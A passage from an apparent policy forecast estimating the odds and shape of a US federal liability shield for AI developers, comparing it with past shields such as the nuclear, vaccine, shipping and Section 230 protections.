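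The remaining 5% allows for a military crisis that revives the race argument, or a last-minute bargain in a bill Congress has to pass. A committee approving broad immunity with votes from both parties would be an early sign that 95% is too high.

**Duties or an expiry date.** Four of the eight shields in the earlier comparison came with duties, an expiry date, or both. The nuclear and rocket laws had both, vaccine makers had to help pay for a compensation fund, and the Year 2000 law expired. An AI shield is more likely than the past ones to include at least one, because the Lummis bill and the 2026 congressional drafts whose terms are known all put duties on developers. Duties are more likely than an expiry date, since the *FRONTIER Act* has duties but no expiry date for its limits on states.

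This prediction may never be tested. Trump has opposed mandatory AI rules, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto, which favors light regulation. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could overcome that opposition and that legislation was more likely than people expected. But a new law could regulate developers without shielding them from liability. The chance of any federal liability shield for developers by the end of 2028 is perhaps 15%.

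**Courts before Congress.** The past cases suggest that courts will narrow an AI liability shield before Congress does. A ruling counts as narrowing only if it allows a kind of claim that courts had previously dismissed under the shield. The Ninth Circuit let a claim past Section 230 ten years before Congress amended it, and Connecticut's supreme court allowed one despite the firearms law, which Congress has never changed. But Congress made the first nationwide change to all three of the main shields that have been narrowed. Lawyers suing AI developers can adapt the design arguments that worked against Snap.

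Courts can also widen a shield, as they did for shipowners, internet services and vaccine makers. The 70% estimate assumes an immunity or a preemption clause, whose limits judges would have to interpret. A fixed cap leaves judges much less to decide, so Congress would probably act before the courts did.

**Five years after a disaster.** Congress narrowed the shipping cap the year after the *Morro Castle* fire and exempted small vessels from it about three years after the *Conception* fire. It passed the sex-trafficking exception two years after a court protected Backpage. These short delays are misleading on their own because they leave out disasters that led to no change in the law. Congress narrowed the shipping cap after two of the seven famous disasters (29%) in which shipowners invoked it.

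The estimate for AI is higher because the public is already worried, critics have draft bills ready, and any expiry date would force a vote. It could be too high if Congress responded to a disaster with safety rules alone, without expanding victims' right to compensation.

**Section 230 and AI output.** This prediction can be tested even if Congress does nothing. Even Inserra, who favors protecting developers, doubts that courts will soon apply Section 230 to generative AI. The prediction is most likely to fail in a case where a model closely summarizes a false article.
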